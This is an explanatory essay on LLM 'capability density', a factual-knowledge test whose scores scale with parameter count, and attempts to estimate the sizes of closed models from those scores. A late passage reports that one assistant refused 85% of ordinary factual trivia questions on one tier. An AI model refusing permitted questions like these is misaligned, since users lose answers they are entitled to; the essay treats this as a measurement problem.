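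According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025), the team measured 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.5 months, a rate of nearly elevenfold a year. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes a fit to 29 open base models that gave a doubling time of 3.3 months.

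The announcement links this trend to falling prices. The price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 was $20 at the end of 2022 and had fallen 266-fold by August 2024. The Densing Law accounts for roughly a 50-fold drop over those 20 months. The rest must have other causes, such as better hardware or thinner profit margins.

There is good reason to doubt the exact rate. In a post about Li's work on the forum LessWrong, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence object that the reference models were a family of tiny models that the team had built itself. They also point out that density is relative to parameters, not training compute. Many newer small models were trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla was, so part of the rise may only reflect developers using more compute to train small models. Their objections are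 brief, and they did not publish a reanalysis.

Li's example of the law also fits a slower pace. Li writes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, but doubling every 3.5 months would give a tenfold gain in about one year. The law follows the densest model at each date, so typical models may lag behind it.

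More recent figures also have problems. AIMultiple's *Intelligence density*, an industry analysis of 99 models released up to October 2026, divides benchmark scores by active parameters, training compute and price. Its index rises from 100 in 2023 to 1,468 in 2026, doubling about every nine months. But AIMultiple switched to harder benchmarks for 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, density rose 4.6-fold on the harder benchmarks and 1.5-fold on the standard ones. Without the switch, the 2025 index would have been about 229 instead of 715.

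At least for skills, a smaller model can outperform a much larger one. PaLM 540B scored 56.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 78.3% with about one sixty-seventh as many parameters.

### A test of facts alone

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, built a test to check whether stored facts follow the same trend. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* appeared in April 2026 and a revised one in July. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because a model can't write questions about facts it lacks. Another 557 come from the database Wikidata, and 97 are mostly handwritten. The remaining 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author.

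Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark does not. Li dropped the questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, which were about 15% of the candidates.

| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | The capital of Norway |
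| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | The founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | The founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | The research field of Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | None | – | The country where the mountain Tadekho Hill lies |

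A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, with half credit for naming a researcher's field without any evidence. Refusals and wrong answers both count as zero. Li tested 201 models and used 93 open ones, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, to fit a line:

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

where $A$ is the score and $N$ the total number of parameters in billions. A model with 27 billion parameters should score 47% and one with 270 billion should score 63%, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. The fit has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

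Part of this regularity comes from how Li built the test. The first five landmarks span a 2,000-fold range of sizes, and each defines a tier with equal weight in the score. A model that answered every question up to its own tier and none above it would gain four tiers, or 57 points, over that range. This is about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the fitted slope. But the tiers do not guarantee that models from 19 developers will lie near the same line. Li also cites Kandpal and others (2023), who found the same kind of relation between size and accuracy on rare facts within the BLOOM family.

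### Facts did not get denser

To test for a trend over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and added the release date to the fit. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model released one month later than another of the same size would perform like one with 22% more parameters and score 1.29 points higher. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may well be zero. For example, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5%, and the newer, slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scored 47.0%.

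Li ran the same analysis on other tests, with scores that the developers had published.

| Test | Open models | R² with size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
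| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about 24 points a year, while scores on the two purely factual tests barely moved. The samples are small, especially for SimpleQA, with ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish. Some of the gain on well-known tests may also come from test questions in the training data.

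Li's most robust result is the flat trend for facts. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis of the April version with controls for developer and model family, without thinking modes, without the open landmark models and under two scoring rules. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. However, they reject Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because the law's proposers never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts.

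### Total against active parameters

Li's 93 open models included 41 mixture-of-experts models, whose total and active parameter counts can differ twentyfold. Total parameters predicted the scores of these 41 models with an R² of 0.67, and active parameters with an R² of 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, because a fact takes up room in an expert even when the current token doesn't use it.

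The gap between the two R² values overstates the difference. Benjamin and Lawrence note that the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range alone lowers R². When they compared how well each count recovers a model's known size, active parameters were only about 13% worse, with a typical error of 1.69-fold against 1.49-fold. They still agree with Li, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters scores like a dense model of 600 billion rather than one of 37 billion.

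Gemma 4 26B, for example, has 26 billion total parameters and, going by its full name, about 4 billion active ones. It scored 45.2%, compared with the 47% that Li's line gives for 26 billion parameters and the 34% it gives for 4 billion.

By this measure, Marin should have room for about as many facts as PaLM, since it has almost as many total parameters. The storage experiments suggest somewhat fewer. Benjamin and Lawrence report that Allen-Zhu and Li found 1.4 bits per parameter in mixture-of-experts models, compared with 2 in dense ones.

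### Where facts and skills are hard to separate

A model that can search the web does not need to store where Tadekho Hill is. It needs the skill to write a query and read the result, which enters the network as tokens in the prompt. The storage limit applies only to what a model can answer from its parameters, so a small model with a search engine can answer far more questions correctly than a large model without one. The small model may still do worse when nothing prompts it to search, for instance if it doesn't recognise a name that matters to the task.

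Search would also spoil Li's test, since a commercial service could look up answers without telling the user. Li argues that this isn't happening, because no model answered more than about 28% of the seventh tier correctly. A search should answer many of those questions, so this is reasonable indirect evidence.

Reasoning is harder for the theory to explain. Writing out a chain of thought can't add facts to the parameters, yet in 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised the score by 2.3 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, equivalent on Li's line to having twelve times as many parameters. The gains were largest in the third and fourth tiers and vanished in the seventh. Li concludes that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. If so, the test measures retrieval skill as well as storage.

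A model can also partly infer some facts from others. The language of a place name narrows down the country, and a model that has learned when most universities in a region opened can guess a university's founding year better than chance. Li tried to remove questions that a model could answer by rule, but acknowledges that lucky or partly informed guesses explain some of the correct answers in the seventh tier, where the median model scored about 8%.

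Many skills also depend on facts. A program that uses a software library has to call its functions by their exact names, and graduate-level science questions require knowledge as well as reasoning. Tests such as MMLU therefore measure both facts and skills, and MMLU's monthly gain in Li's table falls between the two extremes.

Which facts a model stores depends on how often the training text states each one, as Li found, and not on the model's size. For well-known institutions and places, models got the name right in 73% of cases but the founding year in only 47%, since most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Allen-Zhu and Li found that labelling training texts with their source, such as wikipedia.org, significantly increased how much knowledge a model stored, because the model learned to give more weight to sources rich in facts.

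Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, skills and language. If skills come to need fewer parameters, some should become available for facts, and factual scores should slowly rise among models of the same size. These scores hardly rose. Perhaps skills never used many parameters, or developers use the freed ones for something else, such as more skills.

### Estimating sizes that developers keep secret

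OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading closed developers now generally do not disclose the sizes of their main models. The size of an open model is public because anyone can count the parameters in its files. Outsiders usually estimate the size of a closed model from its speed and price, and these estimates are uncertain by more than a factor of two.

Li's line offers another way, because it can run in reverse, from score to size. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which gives

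$$N = 10^{(0.805 - 0.242)/0.159} \approx 3{,}500 \text{ billion}$$

The 90% band around this estimate runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters, a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of five points in the score doubles or halves the estimate. Li checked the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others. Of these predictions, 72% were within a factor of two of the true size, but the method estimated about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

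The estimates for closed models have also changed a lot with the scoring. The April version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. It then raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's text. Small models guess more, so this floor helped them most and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, a given lead in score corresponds to a much larger lead in size. Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor, along with 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also each have a Cape Simpson. In the July version, Li dropped the penalty and removed 89 flawed questions.

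| Model | Li, April | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.74 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.66 trillion | 0.77 trillion |

Benjamin and Lawrence take the differences as evidence that the method is unreliable, and don't claim that their own numbers are the true sizes. Li replied that the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and which open models were used for the fit, and agreed that the test "cannot reliably estimate" the size of closed models. Li also wrote that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work before its release. The July version is more careful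 and gives bands, but it is still the work of one author at a company using a coding agent.

Refusals cause the largest errors in these parameter estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Taken at face value, the scores would mean a drop from 1.1 trillion parameters to about 50 billion. Li attributes most of the difference to refusals and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower limits, though a refusal doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer. The same problem probably explains why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the estimate for Opus 4.6.

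Above a trillion parameters, the line is based on very few models of known size, the largest being DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, could now be added to test whether the trend continues, as the estimates for the largest closed models assume.
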